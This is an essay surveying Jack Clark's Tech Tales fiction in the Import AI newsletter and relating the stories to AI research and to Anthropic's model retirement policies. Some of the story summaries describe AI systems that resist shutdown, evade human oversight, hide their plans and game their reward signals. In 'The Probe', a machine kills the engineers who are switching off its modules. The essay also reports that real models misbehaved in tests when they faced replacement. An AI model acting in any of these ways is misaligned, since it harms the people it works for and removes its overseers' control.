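# Tech Tales, 2018–2020: Jack Clark's short fiction in the Import AI newsletter

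## Import AI, its author and the form of the stories

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence that Jack Clark has written since 2016. Each issue summarises new research papers, company announcements and government policy. Most issues end with a science fiction story, usually a few hundred words long, under the heading "Tech Tales". Clark wrote the stories of 2018 to 2020 while he worked on policy at OpenAI. By 2018 the series was more than a year old and already had most of its conventions.

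Clark describes the newsletter as his attempt to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people, in the belief that societies cope better with change when more people can follow it. About 70,000 people now read it each week, by his own recent count. Its coverage was broad from early on. *Issue 29*, from 2017, covered Ford's billion-dollar investment in self-driving cars, the near-disappearance of human share traders at Goldman Sachs, and a study suggesting that software meant to identify gender from a person's iris was actually detecting mascara. Some readers were specialists, and Clark printed what they sent him, including a former radiologist's estimate that AI would need about fifteen more years to replace his old profession and a list of datasets from Jason Matheny of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

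Clark came to AI as a journalist. He covered distributed systems (software that runs across many computers at once) for The Register, a technology news site, and then neural networks for Bloomberg. He likes to say that he was the only reporter in the world on either beat. At OpenAI he was strategy and communications director and then policy director, and he later co-founded Anthropic, another AI company. Clark's biography lists the Import AI stories among his hobbies, along with hiking and talking to language models. He keeps the back issues in a public archive on his own website, which is the main source for the fiction. The stories appear within the issues, so readers have to page through the news to find them. A reader once asked him on the site for a clickable index, and he promised to set one up.

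### One issue from top to bottom

An issue from early 2018 gives a fair idea of where a story comes in the running order. Clark, in *#82*, opened with neural architecture search, a technique that automates the design of AI systems such as image classifiers. Researchers had cut its computing cost a thousandfold, so that it ran in under a day on a single graphics processor. Five more items followed:

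- a collection of 2.9 million tagged anime images
- the trouble Stanford researchers had in measuring AI performance reliably
- a neural network that flags dangerous web links
- a Facebook tool that speeds up AI code
- a contest for AI players of a game modelled on Bomberman

Each item has a headline, a second line that is often a joke, a summary, and usually a link to the paper or project. In four of the six items, Clark adds a passage labelled "Why it matters", which gives his own view of what a result implies. He argued, for instance, that neural architecture search would shift work from scarce and costly human brains to cheap and plentiful computers, and that this seemed "a worthwhile trade".

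"OpenAI Bits & Pieces", a slot for announcements from Clark's employer, follows the news. That week it contained a blog post about AI systems that teach one another with examples people can understand. The story comes last, and only the heading "Tech Tales" separates it from the news. It is titled "The AI game preserve", and under it Clark lists a few "things that inspired this story".

### From "Crazy&Weird" to "Tech Tales"

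For the first few weeks, Clark treated the fiction as an experiment. He asked readers whether they wanted something "crazy&weird", they voted yes, and he ran the first piece in issue 17. He wrote issue 15 in the week of the US presidential election, so the first story dates from the second half of November 2016. When the slot was three issues old, he printed the heading "Weird&Crazy" in *Issue 19.5*, a special edition for the machine learning conference NIPS, but told readers he was saving the piece itself for the regular newsletter.

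It describes an unlit factory in China in 2025. The software that runs it learns by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards or penalises a system for what it does. It simulates the production line repeatedly and passes each improvement on to the real robots. When it cannot diagnose a fault, it sends pictures to an online marketplace where human engineers work out a fix. Another part of the factory invents new products, drones fly the promising ones to a focus group, and sales figures determine how much of the factory switches to making similar products. With no dialogue or conflict, it reads more like a forecast than a story, and Clark's subject line, "AI & the future of manufacturing", suits a forecast too.

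A week later he wrote a scene with a character, an architect in Seattle who is selling a house whose walls change colour to match the owner's clothes. The story in issue 19 came from a reader, Jack Galler, who imagined a phone that composes a new song for each moment of a walk. Clark's story in issue 20 follows a family hiking in Yosemite with two drones flying behind them. The mother makes her son land the drones because she cannot hear an owl over their fans. At Thanksgiving the grandparents watch the recording of the hike, and the family has to explain why part of it is missing.

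That was the last story to appear as "Crazy&Weird". Around the end of 2016, Clark renamed the slot "Tech Micro Tales" in issue 21, then settled on "Tech Tales" in issue 22.

### The early form

The first Tech Tales had no titles. Each opened with a year and a place in square brackets. Of the ten stories in issues 20 to 29, nine are set between 2019 and 2025, and the tenth is set on a moonbase in 2035. Clark mostly wrote about a world less than ten years away, using elements his readers would have recognised from their own work.

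The story in issue 29 is typical. The bracketed note sets it at an embassy in Beijing in 2025. Before dawn in midwinter, a flock of drones drops thousands of tiny chips over the building. They hiss on the roofs and look like metallic snow in the searchlights. The staff use vacuum cleaners and small mops and hire an outside crew, but the chips keep falling and people eventually resign themselves to them.

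Each chip is a weak sensor with a small AI processor, which switches on a microphone when it detects certain phrases. The chip then waits, using almost no power, for an encrypted call from government drones that fly over to collect the data. Some chips that end up indoors leave with the rubbish, and others have plastic barbs that catch on a trouser leg or a shoe and get carried back outside. Some people call the chips "State Dust". Each chip records little, but there are so many that a machine can piece together the fragments for a building or a whole country.

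This story has no named character and no turning point. Clark describes the mechanism in detail, including the barbs, and how quickly people get used to it. The idea came from earlier in the same issue, where he reported on a real deep learning chip from the University of Michigan, 7.1 square millimetres in area, and joked that people might one day find such things in their shoes after a walk on the beach.

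Some of the early stories are less bleak. In issue 22, a developer mutters "Move fast and order butter" as he tries, at two in the morning, to find out why his company's inventory system has started ordering huge quantities of butter. His bosses had told a thousand programmers to work in fast, loose teams and then to put AI first, and now he has ten applications chained together, written in ten different coding styles.

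### The inspiration note

By issue 47, in June 2017, Clark had begun to tell readers where the ideas for his stories came from. In issue 52, he followed a story about a robot arm that will build nothing but fractals with a line headed "Technologies that inspired this story". Eleven of the sixteen issues from 47 to 62 have such a note. The heading varied. He usually wrote "Technologies" that year, as in issue 62, but he tried "Ideas" in issue 57 and had moved to "Things" by issue 82. "Things" suits the notes better, since he had already credited a drum sound from a Nick Cave song.

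The notes also help readers judge how much credit to give an author of near-future science fiction when something similar happens. In issue 56 Clark imagined a Bitcoin company that turns its skills to building computing centres for AI. A few hours after he sent the issue, he came across a report in Quartz that Bitmain, a Chinese Bitcoin company, was using its experience in chip design to make AI processors. "Spooky!" he wrote the following week. But his note to the story cites an earlier Quartz article about a visit to a Bitcoin mine. He had been reading about the same industry, so the match looks more like a sensible extrapolation than a prophecy.

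### Recurring forms

In the summer of 2017 Clark wrote mostly in the second person. The main character is "you" in eight of the nine stories from issues 47 to 55, and may be a scammer, a grieving lover or a robot on the run. The story in issue 53 comes closest to a memoir. Its bracket reads "1985-2030. A life." "You" and a woman fall in love when young, drift apart, but stay in touch. She goes into robotics, while "you" make gloves and clothing that let people feel objects in virtual reality. When she falls ill, they use the equipment to hold hands across time zones. After her death "you" go back to the simulated beaches and try to recreate only the pressure of her hand, because recreating all of her "would be crass".

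He also wrote stories as official paperwork. Issue 60 consists of two incident reports from an American government bunker in 2029. Years earlier the United States had planted a semi-autonomous cyberweapon in another country, and a hurricane then cut one copy of it off from the internet, so the shutdown command could not reach it. The second half of the story is mostly a list of times. At 07:30 the data centre that holds the weapon reconnects to the public internet, at 07:31 its lights go out, and at 08:27 the Americans cut an entire continent off from the network. Clark replaces the names of countries, agencies and places with the word "REDACTED", so the reader never learns where the disaster is happening. He had used the same device two issues before, in a detective's report on hijacked delivery drones in Portland.

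In a gentler variant, Clark puzzles the reader first, then explains the scene in a comment from a later date, as if it were history. The story in issue 27 seems to describe a bad-tempered card game among players with names like Earl Sewer and Sarah Market. A closing note explains that the scene is an art installation, in which the artist has recast the dealings of AI traders for electricity, retail and infrastructure firms as footage of prisoners playing cards. In issue 26, two astronauts struggle with a moonbase computer stuck on the question of whose life to save, and a "class note" informs students that viruses of this kind were common in the late 2020s.

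Other stories cover long stretches of time and have hardly any people in them. The one in issue 62 follows a program nicknamed the Ice Giant, which learns to cross a simulated moon and then goes to the real one in several robot bodies. Most of the plot depends on fleet learning, in which many machines pool their experience so that each improves. Many of the first robots fail on terrain that the simulator left out, but one keeps going, and soon most of the machines on the moon run variants of its mind. The central idea in issue 54 is closer to a world model, a system's learned internal simulation of its surroundings, which it uses to predict what happens next. In that story, "you" hike through Death Valley burying sensors so that a machine called Rudy can add a desert to the world it simulates.

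Some stories are almost entirely dialogue. The fractal story in issue 52 starts as an exchange between two unnamed speakers over a bad video link, with no narration except descriptions of the picture. One asks what "it" built today, and the other says a pyramid with holes in the middle. Clark took this further in the story in issue 82, which he laid out like a play script, with stage directions in brackets. The speakers are three AIs called AI01, AI02 and AI03, and the humans who run their simulation have no lines.

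## Stories about surveillance, robots and AI in daily life

In many of the 2018 stories, people live with AI systems that they did not build and only half understand. These people include a hospital patient, museum visitors, a police detective and care home residents. This section draws on a selection of stories from issues 75 to 110, which Clark sent out in the first eight months of 2018, so it cannot show whether the mood of the series changed in 2019 and 2020.

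### The exoskeleton in issue 80

The untitled story in issue 80 is set in 2032, in a Midwestern hospital run by the VA, the US government's health service for former soldiers. The narrator, John, hurt his back on a tour of duty "somewhere hot and resource-laden". He begins with a physiotherapy session in 2025, where he is trying to walk between two bars while a nurse called Alice again urges him to have a procedure he dreads. He swears at her, refuses, and falls over before he can finish his sentence.

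His back goes into spasm on the mat, and each kick of his leg sets off another. When the spasms pass, he finds he has crushed a cup of water and soaked his clothes, as if he had wet himself. He mumbles into the mat that the device looks like a landmine with spider legs. Alice pretends not to hear. He gives in, and she softly says, "Commence exo protocol".

The exo scuttles into the room, lands on John's back and pushes its legs into the base of his spine. He screams that Alice is a liar and that he will kill her, then passes out. He remembers none of this and knows it from the hospital's CCTV footage, which also shows the machine swaying from side to side as it presses itself into him.

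A day or so later he wakes, leaps out of bed to confront the staff, and is halfway into the corridor before he realises what he has done. The day before, that distance would have taken him ten minutes on crutches. Alice is delighted and asks him to get dressed.

Three years on, John has linked exos on his elbows and knees as well, and is considering one for a twitch in his neck. The exos improve through fleet learning, and millions are now in use worldwide. He is stronger, faster and more precise than people without one. He also has a nightmare about an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that wrecks electronics. In it, the exo rips out his back muscles as it jumps away, then curls up like a dying beetle. He puts the chance of this below one per cent and thinks the exos are well worth the risk. At the end, he says he sometimes wakes at night to find the metal gently rocking his body,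 like a mother with a child.

The same parts of the exo that help John also make him dependent on it. The legs in his spine let him run, but in the nightmare they tear him open. Each exo he adds makes him stronger, but also means more of his body will fail if the system does. Clark has the machine sway both when it forces its way in and when it soothes him. John's consent is mixed too. He says yes to a nurse, who turns out to be right, while he is on the floor in pain, then withdraws his consent as soon as the needles go in. He would clearly choose the exo again, but by then he could hardly walk without it.

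### Watching and being watched

In the 2017 story about the Beijing embassy, people put up with sensors that an unseen government had dropped on them. In the 2018 stories, the people being watched are often more cheerful, and the narrator of one story is on the watching side. In *Import AI* #83, Clark describes a security camera at an unnamed facility. Bird droppings leak through its badly assembled casing and fuse the vision chip. Nobody has the budget to replace the camera, so it stays on the network, blind, and learns to predict from sound and vibration what the other cameras would report.

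Then burglars arrive in latex masks printed with adversarial examples, patterns that make an image classifier mislabel objects. The working cameras report three chairs running down the corridor at 15 kilometres per hour, while the blind one reports eight people. A guard thousands of miles away checks the footage and calls the police, who arrest the intruders and find that two have guns. The staff hang a medal on the camera and train the other cameras to read the medal as "good job". In this farce, surveillance protects people because of a fault that sensible maintenance would have removed.

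"Play X Time", in issue 84, takes place in June 2022 at an expensive private nursery. A 3D printer running software called ToyMaker makes a Möbius strip, a loop with a single twist. When a child sneezes on it and rubs the snot over the surface, the camera on top of the printer turns toward it. Soon the children are passing the strip around to make the camera follow it. At night the software simulates the classroom to test how children might react to other objects, and it shares what it learns with about a thousand printers in similar nurseries. The toys improve, first to a strip strong enough to climb on and then to strips with gears that change their shape. The children gain a toy-maker that watches them closely, but nobody asks their parents, who appear only at dinner, whether a camera may study their toddlers.

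In issue 86, adults willingly take part in an artwork that surveils them. "The Ten Thousand Floating Heads" opens at the Natural History Museum in London in 2025. Cameras photograph every visitor, and each night an AI system retrains on the new faces, chooses a trait, and picks the ten thousand faces in its archive that best fit it. Tablets around the building display these faces, and visitors try to guess the trait. The winners get their names on a microscopic plaque in the basement. The first traits are things like hair colour, and later ones include "regretful about a recent conversation" and "afraid of museums".

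One day nobody can guess. Six months later a PhD student discovers that half the people on display that day have since died of the same type of cancer. The public starts to call the work "The Oracle", and a part of the government that deals with long-term prediction begins to monitor it. The visitors' photographs contained far more information than they or the museum could have known at the time. Clark ends the story without saying whether anyone could have warned the people who died.

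### At work and on the case

The story in issue 75 is set in 2030 on a US East Coast building site where almost all the workers are robots. A large yellow machine, #756, is starting its first day. The robots help one another according to a kind of social credit score, so #756 tries to raise its score by sweeping up rubbish and lifting girders near other robots. At the end of the day, a girder slides off a transporter and #756 catches it in mid-air, which brings no applause but raises its score sharply.

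A week later a human overseer sees on CCTV that the robots now drop most of the girders on purpose, because it is quicker than carrying them down. The industry adopts the practice, and within a few years there are software modules and special grippers for catching girders, and people can tell a building site is near by the sound of metal flying through the air. The method saves contractors time and money. Nobody gets hurt, though it would be unthinkable on a site with people on it, and the few humans who remain find out about it afterwards.

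In issue 89, a detective investigates the killing of a person who was beaten to death in the street. The nearest possible witness is a food delivery robot, which was too far away for its cameras or microphones to record anything useful, and police must return it to its manufacturer within twelve hours. But the robot also has a constantly updated world model of its district. Standing in front of a wall of monitors, the detective moves sliders to vary the model and finds a black smudge that appeared ten minutes after the killing. The model strongly links the smudge to red three-wheeled motorcycles and to running men.

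The robot saw nothing that a court would admit as evidence. It had picked up the crowd, the sirens and a surge in phone use, and had somehow linked them to the motorcycle and the men. Police use the smudge only as a lead to search other cameras, and they piece together footage from eight places before a DNA match settles the case. In the courtroom the robot is mostly a prop for the prosecutor, and the killers go to prison. The robot's maker says nothing in public but uses the case in private to sell its robots to other police forces.

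### Machines that please people

Two stories from the summer of 2018 share almost the same premise, a machine that learns what makes people happy and does more of it. Clark treats it as comedy in *Import AI* #106. A technician is annoyed at having to deal with a companion system from several care homes for the elderly, because it thinks cats are fish. The system had complimented a resident who painted a cat inside a fishbowl during a painting class. The compliments made the resident happy, so it kept giving them, and then suggested the subject to someone else. There are now a few hundred such paintings. "Sentient Laws" prohibit wiping the system, and the technician's best idea is to show it a fish in a cat carrier. The residents have had company and a hobby, and only the repair staff have been inconvenienced.

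In the darker story from issue 107, a rich person who retired at 40 builds a theme park on a private planet, a copy of an early 21st-century town with bars, coffee shops and a phone repair shop. There are two of every business, and the robots that staff each pair compete to be more interesting. They are scored on how long visitors stay, how much those visitors spend and how many newcomers the robots attract. The owner grows old there and comes to see many of the robots as friends.

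Almost fifty years after the owner's death, an estate company sends representatives to inspect the property. They do not come back, and neither does the relative who follows a year later with more of the company's staff. Satellite footage shows them all riding scooters and enjoying the bars, well fed and apparently happy. The company goes to court to avoid sending anyone else, and the case depends on whether the guests are there voluntarily. The score never included whether people could leave, and the care home system didn't measure this either. The two outcomes differ mostly because the park's robots have had decades of practice against rivals.

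### Companies, cities and armies

Some institutions in the stories handle new technology fairly well. In "Drone Buyer", issue 104, delivery drones cause trouble because people like them too much. City planners have approved fifty deliveries a day for a neighbourhood, but then one household starts ordering at all hours. Drones drop beans on lawns at three in the morning and sex toys at four. After neighbours complain, most cities belatedly deal with the nuisance by setting fixed delivery hours for the suburbs, despite protests from companies that their new drones are quiet.

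In "John Henry 2.0" (issue 85), named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill, a company splits a new data centre in two. People design one half using explicit rules, and AI systems learn to run the other. The human team has an almost unlimited budget and works to exhaustion, but still loses. Afterwards the company labels its systems either "need-to-know" or "hell-if-I-know". It must be able to explain the first kind, which mostly handle regulated data. It uses the second kind only where performance is all that matters, and almost never on data about people. The policy is sensible, but a growing number of the company's researchers give up on theory to work on the systems nobody can explain.

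The military fares worst in these stories. Issue 110, one of the shortest and funniest in the selection, consists of messages intercepted from propaganda bots on a small atoll in a disputed zone. Their designers built them to observe their surroundings and write propaganda to suit the local population. The island has no people, so the bots ask the birds, "Is your neighbor STEALING your EGGS?" and recruit them for a "winged strike battalion". The bots work as designed, but nobody checked whether there was anyone to persuade.

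### Warnings and other moods

In the stories where machines work among ordinary people, the tone is usually wry, and any harm is hard to separate from something the characters want. Clark also wrote plain warnings, but these are closer to horror and spy fiction than to daily life. In issue 90, a military supervisor orders an engineer to switch off parts of a deployed system one by one to find out what they do. The door locks, the lights go out, and the fire suppression gas suffocates both men. In issue 102, a task force hunts a self-repairing rogue system through the polluted woods outside a megacity. It kills the system's human helpers and blows up its hardware, then hears rumours that the system escaped anyway.

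Several stories are tender. In "Metal Dogs Grow Old", issue 88, conservationists assign small drones to guard elephants and, later, flocks of birds. The drones learn to follow one group of animals, and some of them begin to die when the oldest animal in the group does. The scientists run simulations, find no explanation and stop interfering. When they notice that these same drones have lived improbably long, they start cheering them on. The drones can also spray poachers with a chemical that marks them for the police and attracts predators. The story in issue 108 is gentler and consists of three haiku by schoolchildren at a robot's funeral, one of which imagines a robot heaven where all the electricity is free.

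### Stories whose dates have passed

The exoskeleton story is the most specific of those whose dates have arrived, although its own dates do not agree. The bracketed date is 2032, but "three years later" than 2025 is 2028. Only the operation can be checked so far. Clark was right that by 2025 hospitals would be using powered exoskeletons to help injured people, some of them veterans, to walk, but he was wrong about the form. Those machines are frames that staff strap to the outside of the legs and trunk, and patients need training to use them. Surgeons do implant electrodes along the spine, mainly to treat pain, but no device walks across a room and installs itself, or gets a patient running the next day. The millions of linked exos and the superhuman strength are set in 2028 or later. Alice's "amazing success rates" are too vague to check.

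The nursery of 2022 is a similar case. Schools had 3D printers by then, and some printers had cameras to catch printing faults, but no network of printers was designing toys from toddlers' reactions. The museum piece never opened in London either. Its basic method, comparing huge numbers of faces by computer, was ordinary by 2025 but already familiar in 2018, so Clark deserves little credit for predicting it. The cancer discovery cannot be scored because nobody in the story knows what the system had detected.

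The predictions in issue 87 are harder to judge because they concern people's behaviour and hardly mention devices. The story is a collection of letters from strangers to an AI company, dated from 2023 to 2031. The 2023 writer believes that the company will sell a robot's body to aliens, and the 2025 writer asks whether its AI gets headaches too. Clark lists comments from strangers about AI among his inspirations, so he didn't need to forecast letters like these. The last letter, from 2031, is a single line from someone who begs the company to keep going because "I cannot be alone any more".

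## Stories about machine minds

Several of Clark's stories from these years are about what a machine feels, remembers or wants. In issue 82, an AI complains that humans tortured it, and in issue 87 a stranger asks whether a company's AI gets headaches.

### Penalties and pain

"The AI game preserve", in issue 82, opens with AI02 approaching a flock of new agents. One of them tries to extract AI02's data and chases it to AI01, who is standing by a simulated tree. The new agents had started eating each other in "the big sim" and could not learn to stop, so the humans retired them. AI02 thinks they are lucky, because a few years earlier the humans would have killed them all. AI03 had not known this. Its designers wanted it to help them reason about the ethics of training, but never told it that agents used to die when training ended.

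AI01 reports that its trainers used "penalty learning", which made certain actions painful. It learned to do other things, but it also developed routines that hurt it in advance whenever it explored. Eventually it stopped learning anything new, which is why it stays in the preserve.

Reinforcement learning routinely uses penalties. Each action receives a number called the reward, and training favours actions that lead to a higher total. A penalty is a reward below zero, such as −1 for a collision. Suppose a task always lasts 100 steps and a programmer adds 10 to every reward. A collision now receives 9 instead of −1, but the best behaviour stays the same because every possible course of action gains the same 1,000 points. So a penalty can't hurt merely because its number is negative. If training can harm a system, the reason must be something else, perhaps the way a signal takes over the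 whole system or makes it dread what is coming. Clark portrays AI01 as having something very like dread.

AI01's breakdown also has a real counterpart. Agents must try unfamiliar actions to find good ones, and heavy penalties can make them so cautious that they do very little. The story departs from the science when AI01 punishes itself and when it remembers the torture, which lets it give its friends a "visceral overview". In a standard set-up, the reward comes from outside the agent, and training changes the agent's settings without leaving it any memory of the episodes that changed them.

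### What happens to retired systems

The conversation in the preserve breaks off when the agents' part of the simulation uses up its processing credits for the month. All the agents, including the cannibals, freeze where they stand, and in 30 days they will carry on without noticing a gap. So the humans have stopped killing agents, but they run them only when the budget allows. AI03 had asked whether the earlier agents really died or were only paused, and for software the difference depends largely on whether somebody keeps the files. A week earlier, Clark had used "kill" in its everyday technical sense to describe a Google experiment that repeatedly discarded the worst or the oldest network in a population.

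Clark returned to the subject of retiring machines in 2020 with "Ghosts" (*Import AI 219*), set in 2040. When people in the story retire a robot, they train a model to emulate it and keep the model on a hard drive. The "ghost" can answer questions but cannot move, act or update itself. This resembles distillation, in which engineers train one system to reproduce another's outputs on many inputs. It is an odd way to archive a robot, since the people in the story could save the original system.

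People then let working robots talk to the ghosts. Some robots go mad, and others become more capable in ways that humans can't work out. People also discuss putting several ghosts into one modern body, and the narrator is sure it will happen: "We'll do it, of course." Nobody asks the ghosts, which can now only answer questions, whether they would like that.

### Buying a memory

The narrator of "Full-Spectrum Memory", in issue 92, is a spacefaring operating system some time after the year 3000. It owns a single memory, which covers a million kilometres of its first flight between the stars and includes every signal it sent and received. Humans give the machines models of reality for particular jobs, such as flying a route or operating equipment. But after the machines' memories improved and the machines began to surprise people, a prominent human declared memory "dangerous", and humans introduced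 a system they call Economics. Machines earn credits for their work and spend them on memories, but wages stay flat while the price keeps rising. Each payment comes with a message attributing the latest increase to "reality enrichment". The machines also have to pay to describe their memories to one another.

The narrator believes the humans are waiting to see which moment it will preserve next, and it does not want them to find out. It plans to save its credits until humans are gone, then buy a stretch of its own life and relive it again and again. Clark's bracketed heading describes the text as an intercepted communication, so somebody is reading it and the plan may already have failed.

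In his inspiration note, Clark names two real systems, the Neural Turing Machine and the Differentiable Neural Computer, which DeepMind researchers built in 2014 and 2016. Each pairs a neural network with a separate table of numbers. The network reads from the table by giving every row a weight and taking the weighted average. It also uses weights when it writes, to set how much of each row to erase and what to add. Small changes in the weights produce small changes in the result, so training can gradually improve the network's choice of what to store and where to look. The Differentiable Neural Computer could plan journeys on a map of the London Underground stored in its table.

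Such a table is more like scratch paper than a diary, and nothing in it corresponds to the narrator's claim that it can "still feel myself, there". The narrator also knows a lot of history, though it has only one memory. Psychologists distinguish between knowing facts and reliving events, and the machines seem to have to pay only for the second. The narrator has earned its memory, but the humans control the price, charge for sharing it and apparently listen in, so it is unclear who owns it. The humans might reply that they built the machines and had reason to be nervous. The only account comes from a machine that admits it does not understand Economics, and understands "Debt" even less.

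In "Virtual Insanity", from issue 217, a friend of a phone's owner has reprogrammed the phone to train its personality on spam and conspiracy sites, and it now urges the owner to hide from the sun in his fridge. The story is comic until the phone becomes afraid of the night, because that is when it retrains on new data, and it dislikes how the retraining makes it behave. It tells its owner that it does not want to hurt him and cannot trust itself, then says goodbye and resets to a version from six months before. The next morning it asks how it can help him "optimize" his life.

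The owner had been threatening to wipe the phone anyway. The phone may have sacrificed itself for him, or it may be a language model that learned paranoia from paranoid text and finally applied it to itself. Clark's note is consistent with both readings, since it lists lobotomies for AI systems alongside "garbage in, garbage out". The owner can't decide. He tells himself the phone isn't alive, but it feels alive to him, and he goes to bed in another room.

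### Worlds inside worlds

In "Tamaworldchi", issue 81, AIs have taken up their own version of the demoscene, a human hobby in which programmers fit animation and music into a few kilobytes. The AIs build whole worlds, and the rules limit them to the energy of one star, with no black holes and no asteroids added for extra mass. The worlds are inhabited by small people who have small computers and believe in gods, monsters and science. The AIs wear the worlds like jewels and compliment one another on how clever the inhabitants are. The title is a pun on Tamagotchi, the virtual pet.

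Some of the more introspective AIs begin to worry about their own universe because it seems to have a limited resolution, the Planck length. This is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, a scale at which present theories of physics stop being reliable. The AIs spin particles around black holes to look for a deeper truth. Sometimes their dishes pick up a voice among the stars asking how somebody managed all this with "only these branes", apparently because the AIs are an entry in someone else's competition.

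The real technique here is to put many learning agents into one simulation. The simulator keeps one shared state and gives each agent its own view of it. Each agent picks an action, and the simulator works out the next state from all the actions together. The other agents are part of each agent's environment, so that environment changes as they learn. The organisers of Pommerman, the Bomberman-like contest in issue 82, saw this as an advantage because every new opponent creates a new environment that nobody has to program.

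Pommerman agents saw a small grid and had six possible moves, so they were far from able to invent science. Physicists don't know whether space is grainy, so the Planck length is not a known pixel size. Clark's makers, who may be in the same position as their own pets, admire their creatures' thoughts but never wonder what they might owe them. They are about as thoughtful as the humans in "The AI game preserve".

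### Could anyone tell?

In "The Probe" (issue 90), two men investigate a machine that built its own modules during a few billion steps of training, and both suffocate. The engineer, Alex, can only guess what some of the modules do. His supervisor, Nathan, forces him to switch off individual modules to see what changes, a method researchers call ablation. Without module 732 the machine struggles with an obstacle, and without 429 its perception jitters and it crashes. Removing 120 makes no difference, so Nathan tells Alex to leave it off. Neither man hears the door lock at that moment, but audio specialists later find the sound on the recording.

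When Alex switches off module 72, the lights go out, and they come back when he restores it, though the machine isn't connected to them. The machine then won't suspend, and its performance rises above anything the men have seen. Clark ends with gas, banging on the door and a note that the investigation is continuing. The investigators have not managed to reproduce the event.

Ablation shows only what a part contributes to the thing the researcher measures. Alex and Nathan measure performance, so module 120 looks useless. Clark's note cites "Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?", a paper in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of brain research to a simulated chip that engineers already understood. They removed its transistors one by one and found some whose removal stopped only one video game, which revealed very little about what those transistors did. Clark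 departs from the science with the locked door, because software with no link to a lock cannot turn it, and he doesn't explain how it happens. The machine never speaks, so a reader who sees self-defence has to supply the motive.

The inspectors in "The Intelligence Accords and The Enforcement of Them", issue 218, face a similar problem in Chicago in 2032. The accords let them shut down any system above a "sentience threshold". They monitor a small trading business for 30 days and find four machines, all well below the threshold, but only a far cleverer system could explain the profits. The bankrupt firm that made the machines had distilled them from a more advanced model, and when the four collaborate, they sometimes exceed the threshold. An inspector erases one and pays the owner its original price plus inflation.

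The machine gets nothing, and nobody consults it. Under the story's law, sentience is an offence and gives the machine no protection. The inspector infers a conscious being from good trading results, but those are evidence of ability, and a system could be very able without feeling anything. By the time he leaves, the three remaining machines have sold another batch of ideas.

In "The Ghost Parent", issue 214, an agency hires Isaac to find a robot that is frightening campers in England's New Forest. He watches it walk among the deer with an arm resting on one's back, and later sees it carry a wounded fawn away from a trap it has cut apart. The robot is as silent as the machine in "The Probe", and Isaac has no test for it. He judges it by how it treats the deer and decides to leave it alone. He tells the agency that the stranger is probably a farmer or a homeless person, and accepts half his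 fee. Years later, his child finds a deer with a robotic leg.

### From 2018 to 2020

In the three 2018 stories that side with the machines, the machines mostly talk among themselves and humans don't appear directly. In the four from autumn 2020, the machines complain less, and the people who live alongside them have to decide whether to archive them, erase them or leave them alone. The stories still deal with much the same questions, though, and the change may be slight, since all four 2020 stories come from a run of six issues and an earlier story, "The Probe", had already included people.

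Two stories from 2019 are only loosely about machine minds. In *Import AI 140*, Clark has someone ask Alexa for books about people who never existed. Alexa invents several, including the memoirs of a washed-up boxer, and pauses to ask whether the user is okay. In "The Endless Bedtime Story" (*Import AI 176*), a father makes up tales about a lonely dragon with a machine's help and begins to dream of planets made of computers. In both stories, the machine stimulates a person's imagination, and its own feelings hardly come up.

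GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, wrote between 10 and 15 per cent of the bedtime story, and Clark described the collaboration in his own voice. He used the model much as he used post-it notes, to produce many ideas and pick one. He called it "this odd thing" and did not suggest that it enjoyed the work, but he credited it with a few good plot turns, including a flash of fire that disappears.

His other comments in these issues are similarly restrained. Alongside "Ghosts", Clark reported on an older type of language network and saw "slight evidence" that it learns a little as people do, a claim about learning, not feeling. The boldest line in his notes is "an assumption that emergence is inevitable", which he lists with Hammer Horror films as an ingredient of "The Probe". The talk of torture and exploitation comes from his characters. He clearly thought it worth asking whether machines could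 suffer, but he did not say that the agents of 2018 could.

### The Sentience Accords and Anthropic's retired models

Clark returned to the theme after he left OpenAI. In *Import AI 388* (2024), he printed an extract from an imaginary 2030 rulebook, "Operationalization of the Sentience Accords", which sorts AI systems into five levels of consciousness. Companies may release the first two levels openly, but must safety-test the third first. The fourth also requires continuous monitoring, partly for "System Welfare", and only a few governments and their partners may run the fifth. Welfare was missing from the 2020 story, where inspectors erased any system that crossed the threshold. The extract omits the tests for consciousness, which would be the hard part. Clark's note mentions "moral patienthood", the status of a being whose interests count for their own sake. He published another story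 from the same setting in August 2025, and four weeks later an issue of the newsletter carried the question "Will future AIs rescue other AIs from captivity?" under its title.

By then a real company, Anthropic, was thinking about retired systems. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model at retirement and record its preferences, but did not promise to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement and asked for better support for users who would miss a particular model.

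Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users are attached to old models, researchers want to study them, and in fictional test scenarios some models had misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. The last and most speculative reason was the models' possible welfare. The company went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model, and it has a newsletter for its essays because it asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections". Anthropic remains uncertain whether its models have any moral status, and warns that the setting of an interview can bias a model's answers. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* documentation, which now covers Claude Fable 5.2, still lists model welfare among the risks of retirement.

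"Ghosts" is the closest match because people in the story can question an archive of retired machines, although that archive holds imitations and Anthropic keeps the original models. Anthropic says it cannot afford to keep all of its models running, so most are stored inactive, like the frozen agents in "The AI game preserve". Clark co-founded the company, but the resemblance does not show that his stories influenced the policy, and neither announcement mentions them. His note to "The AI game preserve" credits the novelists Iain M. Banks and Greg Egan, who had been writing about artificial minds for decades and whom his colleagues could also have read.

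## How the stories relate to the newsletter's reporting

Each story follows several pages of the week's news, which sometimes inspired it. The clearest case is issue 91, from spring 2018.

### From a shared map to a planetary machine

In that issue Clark summarised a paper by Andrew Davison, who works on simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. A robot that uses SLAM builds a map of a place while working out where it is on the map. Davison expected SLAM to grow into something broader, which he called "Spatial AI". A household robot, for example, would use cameras on its body and perhaps its wrists to build a model of the room, label the objects in it and predict what it was about to see. If the predictions were good enough, the robot would only have to process what differed from them, which would save a lot of computing. Davison also thought devices would pool what they learned in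 a single map of the world. A robot that recognised its location could then download information about its surroundings instead of working everything out for itself.

Clark comments mostly on engineering. He discusses how to test such systems, since the same software may work well on a drone and badly on a robot, and he expects the systems to run on many kinds of chip. He does not ask who would control the map or what else they might use it for.

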